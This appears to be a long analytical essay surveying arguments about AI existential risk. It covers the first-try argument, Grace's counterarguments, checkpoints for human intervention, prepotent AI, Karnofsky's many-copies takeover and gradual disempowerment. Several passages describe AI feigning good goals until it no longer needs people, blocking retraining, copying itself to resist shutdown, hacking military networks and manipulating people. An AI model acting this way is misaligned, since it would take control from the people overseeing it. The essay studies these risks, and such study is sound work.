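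Much of their confidence comes from an argument about learning from mistakes. Researchers develop methods for making AI pursue the intended goals by testing them on existing systems. Those systems can't overpower the researchers, so when a method fails, people can study the failure and try again. At some point somebody builds a system that could overpower everyone, and the methods must work on it the first time, without having been tested on any system with that ability. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023, in a passage reprinted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that you cannot learn from getting this wrong "because you are dead".

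This is why people who accept the argument care more about the line between the two kinds of system than about the size of earlier harms. If ten generations of AI each caused a serious accident, and engineers found and fixed the cause every time, there would still be no case in which the AI could have stopped the repair. An accident that killed a million people would be terrible, but the survivors could still change the design. Fewer deaths in earlier accidents would not make up for a later failure that left nobody able to respond.

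One objection is that AI improves in small steps, so no single step should produce a system very unlike earlier ones. A comment in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that even if progress is continuous, failures that people can observe still differ from failures that kill the observer. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* develops this reply at length with examples from spaceflight and war.

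Engineers could correct mistakes on NASA's Viking 1 lander after launch by sending it software updates from Earth. In November 1982, they sent an update meant to protect its aging battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. The same concern applies to a plan to keep an advanced AI under control by retraining it whenever it misbehaves, since the plan fails if the AI can block the retraining.

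The loss of Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, is an example of a failure that testing missed. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, a condition that engineers could not have reproduced exactly on Earth.

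The essay uses France's defeat in 1940 to answer the point about gradual change. The French had built the Maginot Line after studying the previous war, and expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, probably a week, which would leave time to send troops. German battalions crossed the border one after another, in a continuous process. But they came faster than France could learn from the first of them and rebuild its defenses, so it had only one chance to win the campaign, despite having many chances to win skirmishes.

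These examples show that careful people with good theories can fail at something new, and that a series of small recoverable steps can add up to one unrecoverable failure. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Viking 1 itself was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked for six years. The essay's likely answer is that NASA understood physics far better than AI companies understand their systems, but that is a claim about the state of AI research, not about first attempts in general. France recovered its independence because its allies had survived, whereas the argument requires a failure that leaves no surviving allies.

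Lawfare's review of the book names three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, which are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third matters most to the first-try argument. If the systems just short of superhuman are nearly as capable as the first superhuman one, people may learn most of what they need from those earlier systems and may have their help in checking it. If the last step gives a system a new option that changes its behavior, the lessons may not transfer. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would show which of these is true.

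### The October 2025 statement

The best-known political expression of the view is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions would have to hold, so public opposition could keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that a design was safe. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of which came from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

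The institute's announcement lists an unusual mix of initial signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Russell and Wilczek, who had signed the 2014 article with Hawking, also signed. Bengio's signature is informative because he was once a skeptic. Brundage records that in 2015 Bengio thought AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, and that computers might end up as smart as humans with quicker access to knowledge, which he distinguished from superintelligence.

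Russell described the demand as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a ban until both conditions were met, and nobody has specified how to measure either one. For example, the statement doesn't say who would judge whether a scientific consensus was broad enough, or whether the public in one country could approve a system that affected all the others.

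The announcement also sets a lower bar than the petition. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the petition describes AI that does so at "essentially all" of them. A system that was better than everyone at only 60% of tasks would be superintelligent under the announcement's wording but not the petition's. A prohibition would have to specify which threshold applies, even if signatories might ignore the difference.

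A poll that the institute published alongside the statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the existing pattern of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, said this meant that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. That reads too much into the result, because people who reject unregulated development may still want regulated companies to compete.

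The magazine Persuasion published a call for an international ban, and later a reply arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity in which machines could overtake people, and that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses. A ban would prevent this if only a superintelligence could design the vaccine. Supporters of the statement say they want to keep AI tools that solve particular problems in health, energy and education, so part of the disagreement is about how much such tools can achieve.

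### The warnings from company staff in September 2026

Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said he resigned over recursive self-improvement. He expected it to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" and gain real power and resources (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). This follows Bostrom's sequence from ability to resources to power. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake (The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

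Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was about AI in general, but he connected it to superintelligence in his next sentence. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems that may be more able than their supervisors, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

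Critics told Axios that such warnings are hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would favor the biggest firms. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left the industry. It is harder to rule out for people who still work there, though a company gains little when its own researchers say it has no plan. The warnings are good evidence of what these researchers believe but weaker evidence that they are right, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and, as Axios conceded, outsiders cannot check warnings this vague.

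Experts also disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project said that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, while Mitchell and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI was much further from matching people's general abilities. A later date would make the warnings less urgent, but it would not affect the argument about what happens if someone builds such a system.

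### Katja Grace's gaps in the basic case

Grace (2022), who takes that argument seriously, broke it into three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and listed the gaps in each. The first step is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. The second is that their goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. The third is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

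"Goal-directed" can mean several things. Bostrom's argument works best for a system that always does whatever best serves its goal, because such a system will want to control anything that affects the result. Companies want a weaker kind of goal-directedness. An AI whose job is to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good executive without ever considering whether to build a private army, because it follows a learned pattern of behavior and does not search every possible route to profit. Grace also thought that customers would have a reason to avoid systems that pursue goals single-mindedly if such systems tend to do damage. She sketched one possible future in which demand is mostly for systems that turn an input into an output. That already looks dated, since CBS News reported in 2026 that AI agents were working autonomously and together. But an agent that carries out long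 tasks may still be much less single-minded than the grass counter.

Grace argued that an AI system's goals may only need to be close enough to human ones, since people with different values still live together. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one element out of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compared this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from many pictures almost never do. She accepted one serious exception, a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals. Its real goals could be anything, however closely its behavior matched the examples. The comparison with faces therefore holds only if training doesn't produce systems like those in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

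Grace's strongest objections concern power. She argued that humans dominate other species mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, not because individual humans are clever. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an ordinary American can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat smarter than any person should not be expected to outdo a project of that size alone. Intelligence also gives people less of an advantage over each other than the case for danger from superintelligence seems to require. Grace cited an estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

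These points are strong against the systems Grace had in mind, which she defined as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. They are weaker against a superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts, or against millions of copies that share what they learn. Grace acknowledged that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, and that a set of systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could take over. Her critique does not refute Bostrom, but it suggests that surpassing the best individual human is the wrong threshold for danger, and that the right one depends on how many systems there are, how much of their work serves their own goals, and what rights and positions people give them.

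Grace also applied the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, yet few people think they will end the human race. Defenders can answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that they are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Grace replied that the argument must then state these conditions. She called existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. That is a fair verdict on the argument in its general form, and it counts more against Yudkowsky and Soares than against Bostrom.

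### Would people have chances to intervene?

Other critics accept, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could exist and turn against people, but deny that it could get far toward wiping them out. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that any path to extinction would have several checkpoints. An AI needs people to mine metals, run power plants, make chips and build data centers. It would have no reason to kill them until machines could do all of that, and fully automating the economy would take many visible steps. It could kill many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind. Since a superintelligence would understand its dependence on people, Richards and colleagues expected it to preserve humanity, as humans have reason to preserve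 the plants that make their oxygen.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this as a formal argument. Its premises are that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one, and its conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions. They list five checkpoints and respond to each. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

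| Checkpoint | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | People may not recognize a dangerous system in advance, and competitors may refuse to stop |
| Keeping control of the resources it needs | It could make money on financial markets and persuade people to help it |
| Deciding whether to automate the whole economy | It could manipulate the economic and technical systems that already exist |
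| Refusing it access to weapons | It could break into military networks |
| Switching it off | It could copy itself elsewhere, or embed itself so deeply that a shutdown would do widespread damage |

The last four replies all rely on the definition of superintelligence. If a system greatly exceeds people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it will probably find a way around obstacles people set up. This is reasonable up to a point, but it assumes that superior skill guarantees success, which Grace disputes. Making money on financial markets does not produce a chip factory that runs without workers, and breaking into a military network does not necessarily launch a weapon that needs a person to turn a key.

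The claim about dependence has a different weakness. An AI that needs people has a reason to keep them alive, but it also has a reason to look trustworthy until it no longer needs them. Bostrom predicts this behavior before a treacherous turn. The AI's record of good conduct would grow with each step toward an automated economy, so each step would look safer than the last. Checkpoints help only if people base their decisions on something other than the AI's past behavior, such as a fixed rule against giving any AI control over certain weapons.

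The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. The petition asks for the same thing, though Pinker meant his advice as a reason not to worry. They disagree about whether people will in fact stop, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt it. They note that AI abilities have sometimes emerged unexpectedly, that developers understand little of how their systems work, and that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. They add that companies would find it harder to stop as profits grew. Richards and colleagues can reply that the public and governments would take a visible danger more seriously than they took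 an open letter, but this again requires the danger to be visible.

### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

If every step of Bostrom's argument holds, a superintelligence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe unless people had first learned how to give it acceptable goals or found a way to contain it. The gaps Grace identifies make it less likely that every step holds. The argument still justifies great caution about building such a system, but not certainty that it would cause a catastrophe.

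The argument doesn't show that a catastrophe requires superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe what a system far more capable than people could do, which leaves open what weaker systems could do. A catastrophe doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage either. An AI expert only in biology could release a pathogen that killed everyone, then stop working because nobody was left to run the power plants, without ever having dominated the world. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, but they believe that AI in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions by accident, and that this is more likely with flawed systems than with brilliant ones.

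The threshold in the first-try argument also differs slightly from the one in the definition of superintelligence. It is the point at which a system could overpower people and resist correction, which depends on human defenses as well as on the system. If a country let AI run its power grid, armed forces and communications, a less capable system could reach that threshold, perhaps even one still worse than people at law, poetry or physics.

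Superintelligence is a poor warning line even by the arguments of people who hold this view. The treacherous turn implies that a system's behavior might not change until after it had crossed the line, and the first-try argument implies that people could not learn from having crossed it. This explains why the petition would prohibit developing superintelligence and not just releasing it, since on this view testing the finished system comes too late.

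## The view that catastrophe does not require superintelligence

Other researchers think that systems short of superintelligence could do damage as permanent as the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. Some argue that an AI would need only a few specific abilities, or enough copies of itself, to overpower humanity. Others argue that smaller harms, or many sensible-looking decisions to replace people with machines, could add up to an irreversible loss without any AI overpowering humanity.

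### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define dangerous AI by its effects. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and humanity could not stop the change. The change is unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

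A technology must be both transformative and unstoppable to be prepotent. AI that ran all the world's farms would be transformative in roughly Karnofsky's sense, but it would not be prepotent if people could still turn it off. Nor would a computer worm that nobody could ever remove but that only slowed the internet slightly. The definition's wording about unanimous agreement also excludes any technology that people could stop but failed to because they disagreed.

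A technology can become prepotent without changing, because the definition compares its effects with people's ability to respond. Critch and Krueger give the example of a human conflict that destroys so many resources, or so much cooperation, that people can no longer control or survive a technology they had managed before. Prepotence can also come from a combination of separate projects. In another of their examples, one group deploys a powerful system that manages machine learning projects but lacks one crucial ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the system finds and uses the algorithm. Safety tests on either group's work before release could have missed the danger.

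Critch and Krueger accept that people could probably build a superintelligence and that it would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival. They chose not to start from it because Bostrom's definition covers practically every field, and a system could be dangerous without all of those skills. Bostrom's argument that nobody could stop a superintelligence also seemed to them to assume a system that behaves roughly like a rational agent, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary assumptions. They looked instead for "minimum viable existential risks", meaning specific sets of abilities that could be enough to threaten human survival, and named three.

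Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research. A system with this ability might build a prepotent system, or expand its own activities until people could resist them no better than animals can resist human industry. This is a weak example of danger without superintelligence, because such a system would already meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence in science and engineering.

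Replication speed is the ability to make copies and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus, which can kill a large animal as a side effect of taking apart its cells to make more viruses. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. It only has to solve one specialized problem, getting past the immune system.

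A virus can kill a person, which shows that the more intelligent side does not always win. The example is less useful for explaining how an AI could win, because a virus finds the machinery it needs inside every cell it enters. An AI that made physical copies of itself would need mines, chip factories and power plants, which people run. Software copies itself far more easily, but only onto computers that already exist. Viruses also rarely kill off an entire host species, which would be the closer parallel to human extinction.

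Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger point out that one person's words, at a time of geopolitical unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust. This supports their claim that persuasion can contribute to an enormous catastrophe without superhuman intelligence. But other countries defeated the regime responsible, whereas an AI that influenced every major power at once might leave no outside opponent to stop it.

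A prepotent technology might in principle be good for people. Critch and Krueger think it would probably kill everyone unless its makers took great care, because humans need water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and oxygen levels. Machines do not need these conditions and already operate in space and on Mars. An unstoppable change on the scale of the industrial revolution could push conditions past any one of those limits, and people could not reverse it. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison has the same weakness as Gallow's randomly chosen desires, since companies do not pick AI systems at random. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the risk depends on how much effort goes into safety, and they do not estimate it.

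### Carlsmith's three conditions

Unlike Critch and Krueger, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes planning in his account of danger. He is concerned with systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. It is strategically aware if that model represents reasonably accurately what the system would gain from having power over people.

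A program that designed better proteins than any chemist, but only when someone asked, would have advanced capability without agentic planning. A chess program plans, but its model covers only the board, so it cannot represent the option of resisting shutdown. A system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness could act on the incentives that the instrumental convergence thesis describes. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with radioactive contamination, which is dangerous but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

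These conditions require less than superintelligence, because the system could be mediocre at law, poetry and most other things. It would still have to beat the best humans at something that matters, and its objectives would have to conflict with human interests.

A capable AI system with no goals of its own could contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what its users asked, because a government or armed group can supply the planning and strategic awareness that the system lacks. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no strategic awareness, but people spent years planning the operation. A similar group with far more capable AI might cause a catastrophe before anyone builds a system that seeks power for itself.

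Misuse has limits that an autonomous system might not have. One group can direct only so many systems at once, and its members have to communicate and obtain resources, which police and intelligence agencies might detect. Misuse would be an existential catastrophe only if its effects were permanent.

### Many copies of human-level AI

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not merely manipulate people or leave them less informed.

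The argument relies on the fact that training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy. A developer that finishes training therefore already has the machines to run a great many copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reader's response to the post, summarizes Karnofsky's version. In his scenario, human-level AI arrives by 2036, proves useful in a broad range of jobs and spreads quickly, and there are enough servers to run up to hundreds of millions of copies for a year. In a 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he called this an AI "population explosion". Karnofsky concluded that if AIs with humanlike skills wanted to disempower humanity, and were about as numerous as people, they would be "a civilization-level problem".

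Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the same step with different numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, one million copies would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people, and more if you count the hours people sleep. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or the software they use to respond.

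The copies would need a common aim as well as large numbers. Copies of one model share whatever flaws its training produced, so they might be more likely to pursue the same goal than an equal number of people. But thousands of companies would be giving them different instructions. The copies would also run in data centers that depend on human workers, so the argument by Richards and colleagues about checkpoints applies to them as much as to a superintelligence. The reader who summarized the post found an AI takeover plausible but doubted that it would require so many copies.

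Whether a hundred million cooperating copies would be an alternative to superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes groups, so the copies would presumably not count, but by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, the whole population might count as a single superintelligence. The choice of definition matters in practice because someone who tested one copy would find a competent worker and learn nothing about how many copies were running or what they had access to. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the test would measure the system's capability but miss most of its power.

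### The ordering objection

In an online debate among people concerned about AI risk, one participant argued that a fairly unsophisticated system would probably cause the catastrophe before a more intelligent one could. The participant reasoned that greater intelligence is harder to produce, so the first system able to wipe out humanity would be only just able to do it. Similarly, the participant suggested, humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilization. An objection raised in the debate was that even if a system short of superintelligence could destroy humanity, it might not stay short of superintelligence for long.

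A critic replied that this got the order of events wrong, because destroying humanity takes more skill than making an AI system slightly better, which takes roughly the skill of a good AI researcher. A system that could destroy humanity would therefore already be able to improve itself, and might soon be a superintelligence.

The critic compared AI to a pile of uranium. Below a critical size, a pile gives off little radiation. Above that size, the reaction grows so quickly that the first pile able to give off a lethal dose can give off many times that dose. By analogy, AI would be barely dangerous for only a very short time before becoming far more dangerous. The critic imagined a system that would need a year to destroy the world at its current ability, but only a week after a day of improving itself, and only an hour after another day. Such a system might also choose to delay an attack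 if another week of self-improvement would cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.0001%.

The first participant answered that a system might improve itself far enough to wipe out humanity without setting off a runaway process. This is a good reply, because making one improvement does not guarantee that the next will be as easy. A chain reaction in uranium need not run away either, since engineers routinely use control rods to hold nuclear reactors at the critical point. The participant had also argued that causing a catastrophe takes less intelligence as people hand more control to automated systems. If that continued, the intelligence needed could fall below the level needed for AI research, and the critic's order of events would no longer hold.

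The strength of the objection depends on how long the gap between dangerous AI and superintelligence would last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% in each month of the gap. The total chance would be about 0.2% over two months and about 11% over ten years.

The objection works best against a single system that acts for itself. It is weaker against misuse, because a person with a specialized system may not want to make it improve itself, or may not know how. It also does not apply to a technology that is dangerous only because it replicates quickly, since that technology need not be any good at research. Even where the objection works, if skill at AI research quickly leads to superintelligence, people who want to act in time have to watch for that skill rather than for superintelligence, because the skill comes earlier and is much narrower.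 In 2015, Hawking also drew the line at skill in AI research.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

All of these routes could end in an attack or a takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive, because an abrupt, large-scale event either kills everyone or does damage from which humanity cannot recover. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

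Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices are part of almost everything people do. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after its five problems: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hacked devices attack power grids. Governments monitor their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a bloc centered on China.

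An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No AI in the scenario is superintelligent or tries to take over the world.

The example is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it. It also does not illustrate an important part of the hypothesis, that a modest disturbance could be enough once societies had become fragile, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for healthy societies too.

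If the accumulative hypothesis is right, more evidence is relevant to existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Hinton said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, harms such as discrimination, disinformation and job losses could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Regulators would need to watch how these harms interact, and would miss them if they monitored only the most capable models.

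### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse, even while the economy is booming. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, that these systems have always needed people to function. If AI removes that need, the systems may keep running while serving people less and less.

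People get most of their money by working. Labor has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce coffee, for example, because people who want coffee have wages to spend on it. If AI systems did the work, people would lose their wages and have little to spend unless governments redistributed the profits. A company that kept strict human oversight would also lose business to rivals that let AI make faster decisions, so managers could give up control even if they didn't want to.

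States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' income has a reason to educate and listen to them, and one that depends on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's "rentier states", which rely largely on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Automated police and armies would also remove revolt as a last resort, because a government could predict and suppress one without anyone's cooperation.

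Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys its believers usually disappears with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the minor early example of Sydney, a hostile and emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations online, the text entered later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could then produce the same behavior in other companies' models.

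Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can move the problem without solving it. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies would also have the money and the motive to influence that government. No AI has to deceive anyone in this account, and each one might do exactly what its owner asked.

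The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people are rich and comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence. They count even the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential.

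Critch and Krueger had described a similar future in 2020. In it, automated corporations take over manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can sustain an economy without humans. People then have nothing to trade for clean air or farmland. The machine economy as a whole would be prepotent, although nobody had designed it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later passage in which Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. This personal estimate is far more pessimistic than the 2020 paper, which did not try to show that extinction was likely.

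The argument requires very capable AI, though not superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines become more competitive than humans in almost all of society's functions, which is close to OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI. The ordering objection therefore applies again in a new form. As the critic in the online debate pointed out, replacing most workers, officials and soldiers would take years. AI could be improving itself throughout, so a superintelligence might exist long before the process was complete. The process could still be harmful, but it would be harder to say that people had lost control without superintelligence.

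### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or political power may organize against it before it does. Jedlička calls such a sudden social change a "social singularity" and thinks it could happen even if AI never reached a technological turning point.

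This is a fair criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which public anger appears mainly as riots that deepen the crisis. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation and explain how each could become less effective. Whether resistance works would depend on when people react, because strikes and soldiers' refusals to follow orders are effective only while employers and armies need people. Resistance would therefore work best early, when the loss of influence would be hardest to see and AI would be making many people richer.

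International competition makes early resistance harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems can own. But a country that adopted these measures on its own might fall behind countries that did not, and the most powerful economies could be those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, although they think it is still possible to intervene. Jedlička expects the social conflict over AI to cause some of the most serious disruption, so resistance could itself be dangerous.

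### The permanence objection

A further objection is that even if weaker systems could do terrible damage, the damage might not last. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system could become highly consequential without outperforming humans in every field, but they say this does not show that current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone who claims they could must also explain why people could not survive, recover or take back control.

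Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilization, and the loss of human influence. For outcomes that follow a disaster, they set out a chain of steps and insist that each step needs its own evidence. The steps can overlap, and some disasters may skip one. Applying the chain to Kasirzadeh's scenario shows where the scenario is incomplete.

| Step in the chain | What happens in the 2040 scenario |
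|---|---|
| A hazardous process involving AI begins | Manipulation, hacking, surveillance and job losses build up |
| It has serious effects in the real world | A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents |
| The effects spread widely | Markets crash, riots begin and other infrastructure fails |
| Attempts to intervene fail | Distrust and domestic crises prevent a joint response |
| Civilization as a whole suffers a catastrophe | Regional conflicts grow into larger wars |
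| Survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need | The scenario gives no specific reason |

Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that past civilizations collapsed without causing extinction or ending all hope of recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a disaster could spread, but not why its effects would be permanent. Connections also help recovery, because countries can share medicines, equipment and knowledge. A stronger reply would identify something that survivors need and could never replace.

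The size of the existential risk depends heavily on the last step. Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the probability that it leads to one of the three permanent outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century is 10%. If humanity would avoid all three outcomes in 99 out of 100 such catastrophes, the existential risk from AI-caused catastrophes is 0.1%. If it would avoid them in only half, the risk is 5%. Two people who agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe could therefore differ by a factor of 50 on the existential risk.

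The risk of extinction is especially hard to establish. People live in widely separated places, and some depend much less than others on electricity and global trade. To cause extinction, an attack or accident that killed billions would still have to reach everyone else or leave them unable to survive. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also found a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophic threat.

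The calculation also leaves out existential outcomes that involve no disaster, which Sienicki and Sienicki count separately. In their account of these outcomes, people transfer important decisions to AI, human influence then erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. The transfer alone is not an existential outcome, because people may still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement.

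Kulveit and colleagues answer this version of the objection better than Kasirzadeh does, because they explain why people could not regain control. Citizens recovered power from past governments by withholding taxes, labor or military service, and doing so would no longer give them any leverage. The argument is weakest on evidence, since the closest comparison is with oil states. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a government can stay responsive when it has revenue that does not come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs its workers, officials and soldiers. No country has ever stopped needing all of them, so there is no precedent to show whether the loss of control would be permanent.

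The permanence objection is much weaker against the arguments about takeover. Critch and Krueger include permanence in their definition, because a technology that people could later stop would not be prepotent. The dispute is then over whether anyone could build a prepotent technology. In Karnofsky's scenario, the victorious AIs would prevent humans from recovering, as a superintelligence would in Bostrom's. After a pandemic, a war or a power grid failure, nothing comparable would be working to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

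The most complete arguments that an existential catastrophe could happen without superintelligence involve systems that could do nearly everything people do, whether those systems seize control or people gradually hand it to them. Weaker systems could still kill enormous numbers of people by accident or through misuse, but the argument that the damage would be permanent is much less complete.

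## The view that danger depends on how AI is deployed

The takeover arguments of Bostrom and Karnofsky rely on a capable enough system, or enough copies of one, gaining great power. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that step in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and in *AGI is not a milestone*, which extended the argument a month later. They expect AI to become far more capable and compare it to electricity. They call it normal because they think people can keep control of it with the kinds of safeguards they already use for other powerful technologies.

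### Capability and power

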